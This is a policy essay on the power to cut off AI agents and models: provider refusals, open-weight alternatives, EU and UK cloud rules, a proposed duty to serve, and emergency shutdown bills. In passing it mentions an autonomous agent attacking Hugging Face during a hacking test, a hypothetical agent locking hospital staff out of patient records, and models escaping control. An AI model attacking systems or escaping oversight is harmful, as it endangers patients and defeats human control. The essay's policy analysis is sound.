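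A customer that finds a new supplier after being refused can still lose service. After Amazon dropped Parler, the social network got help from DDoS-Guard, a Russian company. Parler then went offline again when the registry that manages internet addresses for Latin America and the Caribbean revoked the addresses it was using, though Parler had no contract with the registry. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Can a Controversial User Really Get Kicked off the Internet?*, a post by the legal scholar Nicholas Nugent, attributes the revocation to a researcher who had set out to get far-right groups removed.

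Shared logins and payment cards can have the same effect by accident. Suppose each of two providers wrongly suspends one business in 2,000 every six months. If their mistakes are unrelated, a business using both has a one in four million chance of losing both in the same half-year. If one suspension in ten also disables the second account, because the business uses the same login for both, the chance is about one in 20,000, or 200 times as high. A second supplier is therefore much more useful if the business uses a separate login, payment method and contact address for it.

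Rules that require providers to police their customers could concentrate the market further, because some of the cost is the same for a small company as for a large one. Imagine a host with $10 million in annual sales that has to spend $2 million a year, a fifth of its revenue, on identity checks and staff to answer complaints about agents. Amazon would need more staff, but even if it spent $200 million a year, that would be about 0.1% of its cloud business's sales of roughly $184 billion. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, already expects many of the newer cloud companies to struggle to make a profit and some to merge. Exempting small hosts would protect them, but they might then attract customers that large clouds had rejected for good reason.

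### What other suppliers, open weights and own hardware restore

An operator can connect its product to several models, as Cursor did, so that if one provider refuses service, the product can send its requests to another. The operator has to test every model and retest each one when it changes, and it may lose discounts by splitting its spending. An agent that only sends text and receives answers is fairly easy to move, but one built around a provider's own tools for memory, files and scheduling is harder. Many companies in the VentureBeat survey had more than one agent platform, but that doesn't mean the jobs they ran on one could have run on another.

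This arrangement protects against one company refusing service, but it does little if a government orders every provider to cut off access or if all the providers react to the same accusation.

Open-weight models offer a different protection: once an operator has the files, the developer can't retire the model or revoke a key. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. That gap probably doesn't matter for handling lamp refunds, since last spring's best models could already do the job. It matters more to a software company whose rivals use the newest closed models, and to a security team whose attackers use them.

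Most open-model spending also goes to a few developers. According to Menlo, Chinese companies account for 89% of it, and Moonshot AI's Kimi alone accounts for 61%. Those companies can't take back models that people have downloaded, but they could stop releasing new ones, which would leave operators with models that work but gradually fall behind. A government could also forbid businesses to use these companies' models.

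An agent with downloaded weights still needs a machine to run on. The cheapest option is to pay a company that hosts the open model for many customers. That company can also refuse service, but another can serve the same files, so the shop wouldn't have to test a new model. Renting dedicated chips gives the operator more control but costs much more.

The lamp shop's refunds show the difference. The agent handles 200 refunds a day and uses 60,000 tokens on each, for a total of 12 million tokens a day. The estimates below use Menlo's average prices and assume that a private copy of a 100-billion-parameter model needs two chips at $2 an hour each.

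| Arrangement | Yearly cost | Who can still stop the model |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model through an API | About $3,100 | The model provider, or a cloud it depends on |
| Open model on a shared service | About $570 | That service, though others offer the same model |
| Open model on two rented chips | About $35,000 | The cloud host |

The private copy costs more than eleven times as much as the closed model because the shop pays for the chips all day, even though processing its refunds would keep a single chip busy for less than two hours. The largest open models need many more chips, while a small one might run on an ordinary computer but make more mistakes. A large company with steady work for its agents would waste less of the chip time it pays for, so independence is cheaper for the businesses that already have the most bargaining power.

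Buying the hardware removes the need for a cloud host as well. Chips for a capable model cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and someone has to maintain them. The Volokh Conspiracy points out that a website owner with its own servers still needs a commercial internet connection, addresses and a domain name, all of which other companies control. An agent needs less, because it mostly sends requests and doesn't need the public to find it. But the lamp shop's agent would still need its mailbox and payment firm.

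An agent would also need access to websites. Boulos (2025), in *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights*, complains that Amazon blocks ChatGPT and other AI tools from its site, and that Salesforce changed its terms to keep an AI search company from accessing data in Slack, its messaging service. Boulos works for Imbue, which makes tools for AI agents and would benefit from open access, but his examples show that an agent running entirely on its owner's computer can still be unable to do its job if other companies block it.

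### What European and British regulators have done

Competition regulators have focused on making it easier to leave a cloud provider. On December 8, 2026, the European Commission designated AWS and Azure as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law for companies that many businesses rely on to reach their customers. They are the first cloud services the law covers. The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* says that both have held leading positions for nearly two decades, that their proprietary features make switching difficult, and that heavy investment in AI is reinforcing customers' dependence on them.

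The law normally identifies a gatekeeper partly by whether it has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Cloud services had not been designated because their providers sell mostly to businesses, which makes individual users hard to count. The Commission therefore opened market investigations in November 2025 and gave both companies its preliminary view in June 2026. They now have six months to comply and can be fined up to 10% of worldwide turnover for a breach.

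Kirkwood explains that few of the law's rules suit cloud computing. One stops a gatekeeper from restricting users who want to switch between the software services they reach through its cloud. Another requires the gatekeeper to let users move their data continuously and in real time. An operator that fears a suspension could use this second rule to keep an up-to-date copy of its data with another company. But the law's closest equivalent to a duty to serve, a requirement of fair and non-discriminatory access in Article 6(12), covers only app stores, search engines and social networks. A third investigation, into whether the law can deal with unfair practices in cloud computing, is still open.

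Britain has relied more on promises. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished an investigation of the cloud market in 2025. DCD's *"Competition is not working well," says UK CMA concluding cloud market investigation* reports that the CMA wanted AWS and Microsoft investigated further under its new powers. In March 2026 it accepted voluntary commitments from both companies instead. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*, describes the CMA's first progress check, published on October 16. Both companies had linked their data centres directly to rivals', starting with Google's, and dropped their fees for moving data to another provider.

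The CMA now wants customers to be able to manage logins and access across several clouds. This matters for agents because their permissions can be as hard to move as their data. The lamp shop could copy its order database to a new host in an afternoon and then spend days working out which accounts the agent may use. The CMA asked developers to send evidence on the problem by December 3, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use* (2026). It plans another update in spring 2027 and has not ruled out a full cloud investigation.

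The CMA is also considering stricter rules for Microsoft's business software, including rules on how Microsoft licenses it to rival cloud providers and whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Copilot. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) gives February 13, 2027 as the deadline for a final decision.

Like the EU's Data Act, these measures mainly help customers that want to leave a cloud provider. They could make a cut-off less damaging, but neither regulator has required a provider to keep a customer or another provider to accept one.

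### The case for a duty to serve

Ramzanali's essay in Issues in Science and Technology argues that cloud computing has become a utility. Data centres are very expensive to build, large ones are cheaper to run per customer, and customers find it hard to switch. Railways, telegraphs and telephones had similar features, and American law put them under a duty to serve. Ramzanali would extend that duty to cloud providers. He would also make Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell their cloud businesses, so that no company could run both the computers and the AI products that compete on them.

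Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman made a related proposal in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that the layers of AI, from chips to clouds to models, are concentrated, and that lawmakers should use the tools they once used on railways and banks. These include non-discrimination rules, limits on which businesses a company may combine, and public alternatives to private suppliers.

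Nugent would require less. He accepts that a website may reject a user and is mainly concerned with what he calls viewpoint foreclosure, in which private companies together drive a person or opinion off the internet entirely. He wants legal protection for access to the internet's basic resources, such as addresses, domain names and network connections, so that a speaker who owns a server could always reach the public.

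His approach would protect an operator that runs an open-weight model on its own machine, but it wouldn't give anyone a right to use Claude or GPT. That is a serious gap for most operators, since few can afford such a machine. An advantage of his approach is that companies that only route traffic don't need to judge what an agent is doing.

### What a utility may refuse

A duty to serve has always allowed some exclusions. Sitaraman's *Deplatforming* (2023) traces how American law let railways, telegraph companies and other utilities exclude people and conduct if they had acceptable reasons. An electricity company can disconnect a house because of unpaid bills, a tampered meter or dangerous wiring, but not because it dislikes the owner or has sold the house next door a better plan.

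The law also controls how a utility refuses service. In *Memphis Light, Gas & Water v. Craft* (1978), the Supreme Court required a city-owned utility to tell customers how to dispute a bill before it cut them off. A federal gambling law is an even closer model for agents. If a law enforcement agency notifies a telephone company in writing that a line is being used for illegal gambling, the company must end the service after giving the subscriber reasonable notice. The subscriber can then ask a court to keep the line open or restore it. The company doesn't have to decide whether anyone was gambling, and the subscriber knows which agency to challenge.

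A model provider with a duty to serve could still stop an agent that was committing fraud, or lock an account after someone stole its keys. It would have to publish its grounds for cutting off access in advance and apply them equally to similar customers. It could presumably also refuse individual requests, just as a railway that must carry a passenger may refuse to carry the passenger's explosives.

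A duty to serve would have changed some recent cases more than others. OpenAI probably could not have planned to drop Cursor just because it distrusted Cursor's new owner, and would have had to ask for safeguards first. Anthropic was short of computing power when it cut off Windsurf, and a utility with a shortage usually has to ration by a general rule. Google would have owed Noah a quick correction, although the duty can't prevent an automated check from making a mistake. The duty would not have given anyone access to Fable 5 in June, because a utility may not provide a service the government has forbidden.

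Requiring equal treatment also gives little protection against a bad rule that applies to everyone. Boulos argues that websites that shut out all AI agents discriminate against no one in particular, so he wants a specific right of access instead. Anthropic's rule against outside tools on consumer subscriptions applied to every subscriber, so a regulator would have had to decide whether the rule itself was reasonable.

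### Objections to the duty

In Techdirt, Mike Masnick defended Amazon's removal of Parler on the grounds that companies are free to choose whom they deal with and that Parler could go elsewhere. He pointed to Oracle, which was friendly with the Trump administration, already hosted Zoom and advertised how easily AWS customers could switch to it.

Parler found another host within about five weeks, which supports his argument. But a small business with no savings might not last that long. Amazon's share of the cloud market has also fallen since he wrote. His argument is weaker for the most capable models, where Anthropic and OpenAI receive 86% of API spending by Menlo's estimate. A customer refused by both companies could still use Gemini or an open model, and would lose little for many tasks.

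Safety is a stronger objection to a duty to serve for a model provider than for a railway. A railway can inspect a parcel for explosives, but a provider often has to judge a customer's intentions from a few requests. If it had to prove its suspicions before refusing service, it might leave a dangerous agent running during the dispute. Under utility law, an electricity company can cut the power to a burning house without a hearing. A model provider would need the same emergency authority, and someone would have to check that it used it only in emergencies.

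Companies might also invest less if they had to share their best products with rivals. OpenAI would have less reason to spend heavily on a model if SpaceX could demand access and learn from its answers. A regulator could let OpenAI ban customers from using those answers to train rival models, but then either the regulator or OpenAI would have to enforce the ban. This objection is stronger for models than for clouds because leadership in models changes quickly. Google's share of API spending fell from 21% to 9% in a year, by Menlo's estimate, whereas the same three companies have led the cloud market throughout. A rule that takes five years to write could easily apply to model companies that no longer lead the market, though it would probably still cover the leading clouds.

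Regulators can also come to protect the companies they supervise. From 1938 to 1978, the US Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states, and it admitted no new major carriers. An AI regulator that had to approve each provider's grounds for refusal might write rules that only Amazon or OpenAI could afford to follow. The know-your-customer checks that Ramzanali proposes alongside his duty to serve carry some of this risk, unless lawmakers exempt small hosts.

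A duty that applied only to the largest clouds would avoid much of that burden and of the harm to investment. Those companies have many customers to lose to competitors and little need to judge what an agent writes, so they could serve nearly everyone who pays and obeys the law. The lamp shop could then keep a cloud machine to run an open-weight model even if every closed-model provider had refused to serve it, as long as it could pay for the chips.

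## Who should make the decision?

A duty to serve would still leave someone to decide whether a particular refusal was justified. The provider could decide alone, or it could let an outside body hear appeals. Several companies could set up a joint body to decide for all of them. The law could also give the decision to a regulator or a court. Four cases help to compare these arrangements:

- An agent is attacking a hospital's network and has begun to lock staff out of patient records.
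- A model provider wants to stop supplying a coding tool because a rival has bought it.
- An official wants a provider to stop serving a campaign group that uses agents to investigate his department.
- An automated check has mistaken the lamp shop's replies about a recall for fraud and suspended its account.

Agents have already carried out attacks. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes how an autonomous agent running on OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July during a test of the models' hacking skills.

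### The provider alone

Providers now make most cut-off decisions themselves. Their authority comes from their contracts and their control of the machines. Defenders argue that a company may choose its customers, as Mike Masnick did after Amazon dropped Parler. A provider can act in seconds. If it runs the model, it can also read the requests that raised concern, though it knows little about the customer's business. A customer who disagrees can usually only sue, under a contract the provider wrote.

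Senator Adam Schiff (2026) argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that the past decade has shown what happens when Congress leaves technology companies to regulate themselves. His main example is social media. The comparison supports outside checks on providers that do too little, but a suspended customer complains that the provider did too much.

### The provider with an outside appeal

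Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known attempt to let outsiders overrule a technology company. Facebook, now Meta, set it up in 2020 and put $130 million into a trust to pay for it, which made it harder for the company to punish the Board for an unwelcome decision. The Board hears appeals about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Its authority comes from Meta's promise to carry out the Board's decision on each post unless doing so would break the law.

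The Board's decision on Donald Trump shows what such a body can achieve. Facebook suspended his account indefinitely the day after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. In May, the Board agreed that Facebook had good reason to suspend him but objected that its rules did not provide for indefinite suspensions. It gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty, and Facebook chose a two-year suspension. Anthropic's terms set no limit on how long a suspension may last, so a similar body could raise the same objection.

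Meta kept control of most other matters. In June 2023, the Board ordered it to remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. The Board also recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months, but its recommendations are not binding. Meta removed the video and refused to suspend the accounts. Meta also writes the rules that the Board applies, and it rewrote its hate speech policy in January 2025 without waiting for the Board's view.

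The Board hears very few cases. By the end of 2021, users had submitted more than 1.1 million appeals and the Board had decided 20 cases, about one for every 55,000 appeals. It overruled Meta in 14 of them, but because the Board picks difficult cases, that share doesn't measure how often Meta's decisions are wrong overall. The Board has dealt almost entirely with individual posts, and it didn't announce its first case about a permanently disabled account until January 2026.

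An appeals body for AI customers could work faster if it wrote shorter decisions. If it heard 1% of the 398,000 appeals that Anthropic received in the first half of 2026, it would get about 22 cases a day. Eight full-time reviewers could keep up if each case took two hours. They would need the flagged requests from the provider and the order records from the customer, and with both they might learn more than either side knew alone.

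### A joint industry body

Providers have good reason to cooperate, because an attacker banned by OpenAI can open an account with Google an hour later. A joint body could warn every provider at once and notice patterns that no single company can see.

Members of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, share digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos, and each company decides for itself what to do when it finds a match. The US brokerage industry gives more power to its self-regulator, FINRA, which can expel a firm from the business under a federal statute and the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Even that supervision may not be enough. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the firm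 would probably have gone out of business while it waited.

A joint body without a statute behind it would get its authority only from its members' agreement, and courts applying antitrust law are suspicious of agreements among competitors about whom to serve. The closest precedent is *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963). The exchange told its members to disconnect the private telephone lines of Harold Silver, a Dallas securities dealer. The Supreme Court held that the exchange had broken antitrust law because it gave him no notice or chance to reply and refused to tell him why. Under later cases, the lack of such procedures is less decisive by itself, but AI companies that jointly cut off a shared customer without explanation would be taking a similar risk.

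AI companies can be sued for discussing safety together. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing down AI development was an agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that the companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

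The subscribers would find it hard to prove their case with only public statements, because competitors can hold the same opinion without agreeing to act on it. Parler lost its antitrust claim because it lacked evidence of an agreement. If a joint body voted to cut off a customer, its minutes would contain that evidence.

Congress could grant an exemption from antitrust law. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June would exempt some joint work involving AI, with limits for companies that act in bad faith. However, most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption and preferred guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for sharing warnings about an attack, but it would be a weak basis for a common blacklist.

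### A regulator with power to block

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei compares the most advanced AI models to aircraft and argues that the government should be able to block or reverse a model's release if outside testing finds unacceptable risks. He would limit this power to risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. He also wants safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Days after the essay appeared, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Rozenshtein finds this ironic, since Amodei presumably did not intend an order based on disputed facts and no clear standard.

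Anthropic has since shown members of Congress a confidential draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and proposed placing evaluators inside the companies and giving the government power to block risky training. He also proposed that companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

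By early December, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

#### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes an unusually detailed emergency procedure in the July version of the bill, which Trahan has revised since the summer. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Secretary would have to find an imminent risk that the model would contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single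 incident. The incident would have to involve certain weapons, a cyberattack or other serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escaped control.

A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent to wait. A final order would last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to the federal courts in Washington.

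Commerce met few of these requirements in June. The time limits alone would not have brought Fable 5 back sooner, because a provisional order followed by a final one could keep a model offline for 135 days, and Fable 5 returned in less than three weeks. The hearing and the duty to give reasons would have mattered more. The July bill would have made this procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but a determined Secretary could still claim to be acting on other grounds, such as the risk that a model would reach foreign adversaries.

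The Foundation for American Innovation had attacked the administration's voluntary framework as licensing in disguise, but it called the original FRONTIER Act unusually promising. The revised bill remains the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

#### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on December 3, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the testing. Hashim and colleagues think the act would in effect put the administration's current practice into law. A developer could at least challenge a refusal in court.

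The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the companies' own staff, used them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders, which might help the hospital recover its losses.

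The sponsors' November outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), promised due process and a targeted emergency power for "serious and immediate danger". That phrase leaves more to the Secretary's judgement than the numbers in the FRONTIER Act do. The emergency power would take effect almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months, so for over a year the government could halt a model while the safety standards did not yet apply.

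Rep. Ted Lieu's separate "kill switch" bill would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar emergency power. A company that ignored a shutdown order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, Roll Call reports.

#### Who would benefit from the rules?

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to serve the regulated companies instead of the public. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that he made the same charge against Amodei's November plan. Out of Control's newsletter article *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, which quotes an earlier version of his charge, also opposes a licensing agency. But it considers the June order worse, because a few officials took down a product that millions of people used and didn't explain why.

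The charge has some basis. Anthropic drafted its own bill, which would let AI companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that wants to keep a client would still have a reason to be lenient. Testing also takes up a smaller share of a large company's income than of a newcomer's.

The July FRONTIER Act dealt with that last problem by requiring outside verification only of companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development. Few start-ups come near either figure. Whatever Anthropic's motives, a rule requiring officials to give reasons would help its competitors too. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* also calls for Congress to write clear standards and transparent procedures, so its position on procedure is closer to Amodei's than the argument about capture suggests.

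A regulator's decisions also depend on its staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's plan for mandatory federal testing would be binding only as far as the testing agency could keep pace with new models. Government staff might test models from the five or so leading companies faster and more independently than private assessors could. They could not also review every suspended refund agent, and the three proposals don't require this, since all three concern dangerous models rather than customers whose accounts a provider has closed.

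### A court order

The Manila Principles would leave most decisions about restricting content to the courts, and Cloudflare's chief executive has often said he would prefer that too. A judge's authority comes from the law, and a higher court can correct mistakes. Judges normally hear both sides, but they know only what the parties tell them, and they may have to learn how an agent works from lawyers who are each arguing for one side.

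Courts can act quickly in urgent cases. In February 2010, Microsoft asked a federal court in Virginia for help stopping Waledac, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. The judge ordered the company that ran the .com registry to cut off 277 web addresses before the network's unknown operators could learn of the case and move the network elsewhere. Under the federal rules, an order issued without notice to the other side normally lasts no more than 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause, and the other side can ask to lift it on two days' notice.

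### How the four cases come out

| Who decides | Attack on a hospital | A rival's product | An official's critic | A false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider alone | Within minutes, if it notices | Judges its own interests | Depends on its courage | Reviews its own mistake |
| Provider, with outside appeal | Same speed, then a check | Only if the appeal covers it | Can expose pressure it learns about | Good, if the review is quick |
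| Joint industry body | Can alert every provider | May be an illegal boycott | One target for pressure | Can spread the mistake |
| Regulator | Probably hours or days | A job for competition authorities | Dangerous if the official runs it | Too many small cases |
| Court | Useful mainly afterwards | Enforces the contract | Strong, if the official must ask | Too expensive |

In the hospital case, speed matters most. Staff who can't see a patient's allergies need the attack to stop in minutes, and only a provider can do that without waiting for someone else. A joint body can help keep the agent from restarting elsewhere by passing on the attacker's details. A regulator would probably act too late. An attack on one hospital might also kill three people without meeting the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and the regulator's main power under the bills, suspending the whole model, would stop agents that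 other hospitals rely on. A court order could keep the attacker from returning, much as in the Waledac case.

Nobody needs to decide in minutes whether to drop a rival's product, so there's time to hear both companies. The provider is the worst judge because it gains from the refusal. An outside appeal might not help, since a provider that designs its own appeals body has every reason to exclude commercial decisions. Competitors on a joint body would have an even stronger interest in the result. A court can enforce a notice period like Cursor's, but it can't add one to a contract that lacks it. Competition authorities are better placed to look at the whole market, but an investigation may take years, and the product might not last that long.

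A regulator with power to block could do the most harm in the case of the official's demand. If the official runs the regulator or can have its head dismissed, the critic's protection depends on written findings and on judges willing to question them. A single provider can refuse the demand, but one with large government contracts has a lot to lose by refusing. A joint body would let the official press one organisation instead of each company separately. Requiring a court order protects the critic best, because the official must then name a law and produce evidence. This works only if informal requests are also illegal or at least public. Otherwise the official can telephone the provider, which can then say that the group broke its usage policy.

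The lamp shop's false alarm is a much smaller dispute, of the kind that happens most often. A lawsuit would cost far more than the shop pays for its model, and a regulator with a few hundred staff couldn't hear thousands of such cases a week. The provider could fix the mistake in an hour if someone read the shop's reply, and an outside reviewer gives the provider a reason to read it. A joint body might make things worse by passing the fraud flag to every other provider before anyone had checked it.

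### Acting first, with outside review by a deadline

No single decision-maker does well in all four cases, so lawmakers could split the authority. A provider would act alone in an emergency, but an outside body would have to review the decision within a fixed time. The provider would notify the customer and the reviewer the same day, hand over the flagged requests and disclose any contact with a government about the customer. The reviewer might then have 72 hours to confirm, narrow or lift the suspension, and either side could appeal to a court. Dropping a rival's product would not count as an emergency, so the provider would have to give notice and keep supplying it until the review ended.

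US securities law already works partly like this. The SEC can suspend trading in a stock immediately, but for no more than ten business days. In the 1970s, it got around this limit by issuing a series of short orders that kept one company's shares suspended for over a year. After those suspensions had ended, the Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Sloan* (1978) that the commission could not keep renewing a suspension on the same facts. A provider could also use a series of short suspensions, lifting one on the third day and imposing another on the fourth. The July FRONTIER Act sensibly requires a new finding before each renewal, though an official who wants to renew an order can often find something new to cite.

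The plan also depends on what counts as an emergency. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that a law can authorise a shutdown in one sentence, but it is much harder to know what evidence should trigger one and whether anyone has tested the procedure. If the definition of an emergency is loose, a provider can describe a commercial dispute as a security risk. OpenAI's fear that SpaceX would train models on its answers was partly commercial and partly about security. If the definition is strict, a provider may hesitate while the hospital's records disappear.

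Someone also has to decide what happens if the reviewer misses the deadline. Restoring access automatically would protect honest customers. In the earlier fraud-check example, about ten honest agents were flagged for each fraudulent one, so restoring them all, with payments still blocked, would probably do more good than harm. But automatically restoring an agent suspected of attacking a hospital would be reckless, even though it might be innocent. The default would therefore have to depend on how serious the suspected harm is, which would give providers a reason to classify doubtful cases as more serious.

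Seventy-two hours can also be too long. The bookkeeping firm with filings due on Friday would lose most of its working week, and winning the review wouldn't bring back a client who had left. Shorter deadlines would need more reviewers, and reviewers in a hurry tend to trust the provider because it has the logs. Compensation for wrongful suspensions would reduce both problems, but providers would probably oppose it more strongly than any other part of the plan.

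It could be hard to keep the reviewer independent. If providers fund it voluntarily, they can withdraw when it becomes inconvenient. If a government funds it, the campaign group has to trust a reviewer whose budget may depend on the people the group investigates. A compulsory levy on providers, with fixed terms for the reviewers and a right of appeal to the courts, would be better than either, but it would require a statute. An operator working in several countries would also need several reviewers, who might disagree about the same account.

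Reviewing suspensions afterward doesn't help when a provider fails to act. If the provider dismisses the hospital's call as a hoax, there is no suspension to review. The hospital would need its own way to reach the reviewer in an emergency, with someone on duty overnight to answer. Even then, if an agent runs an open-weight model on hijacked machines in three countries, there might be no provider the reviewer could order to stop it.
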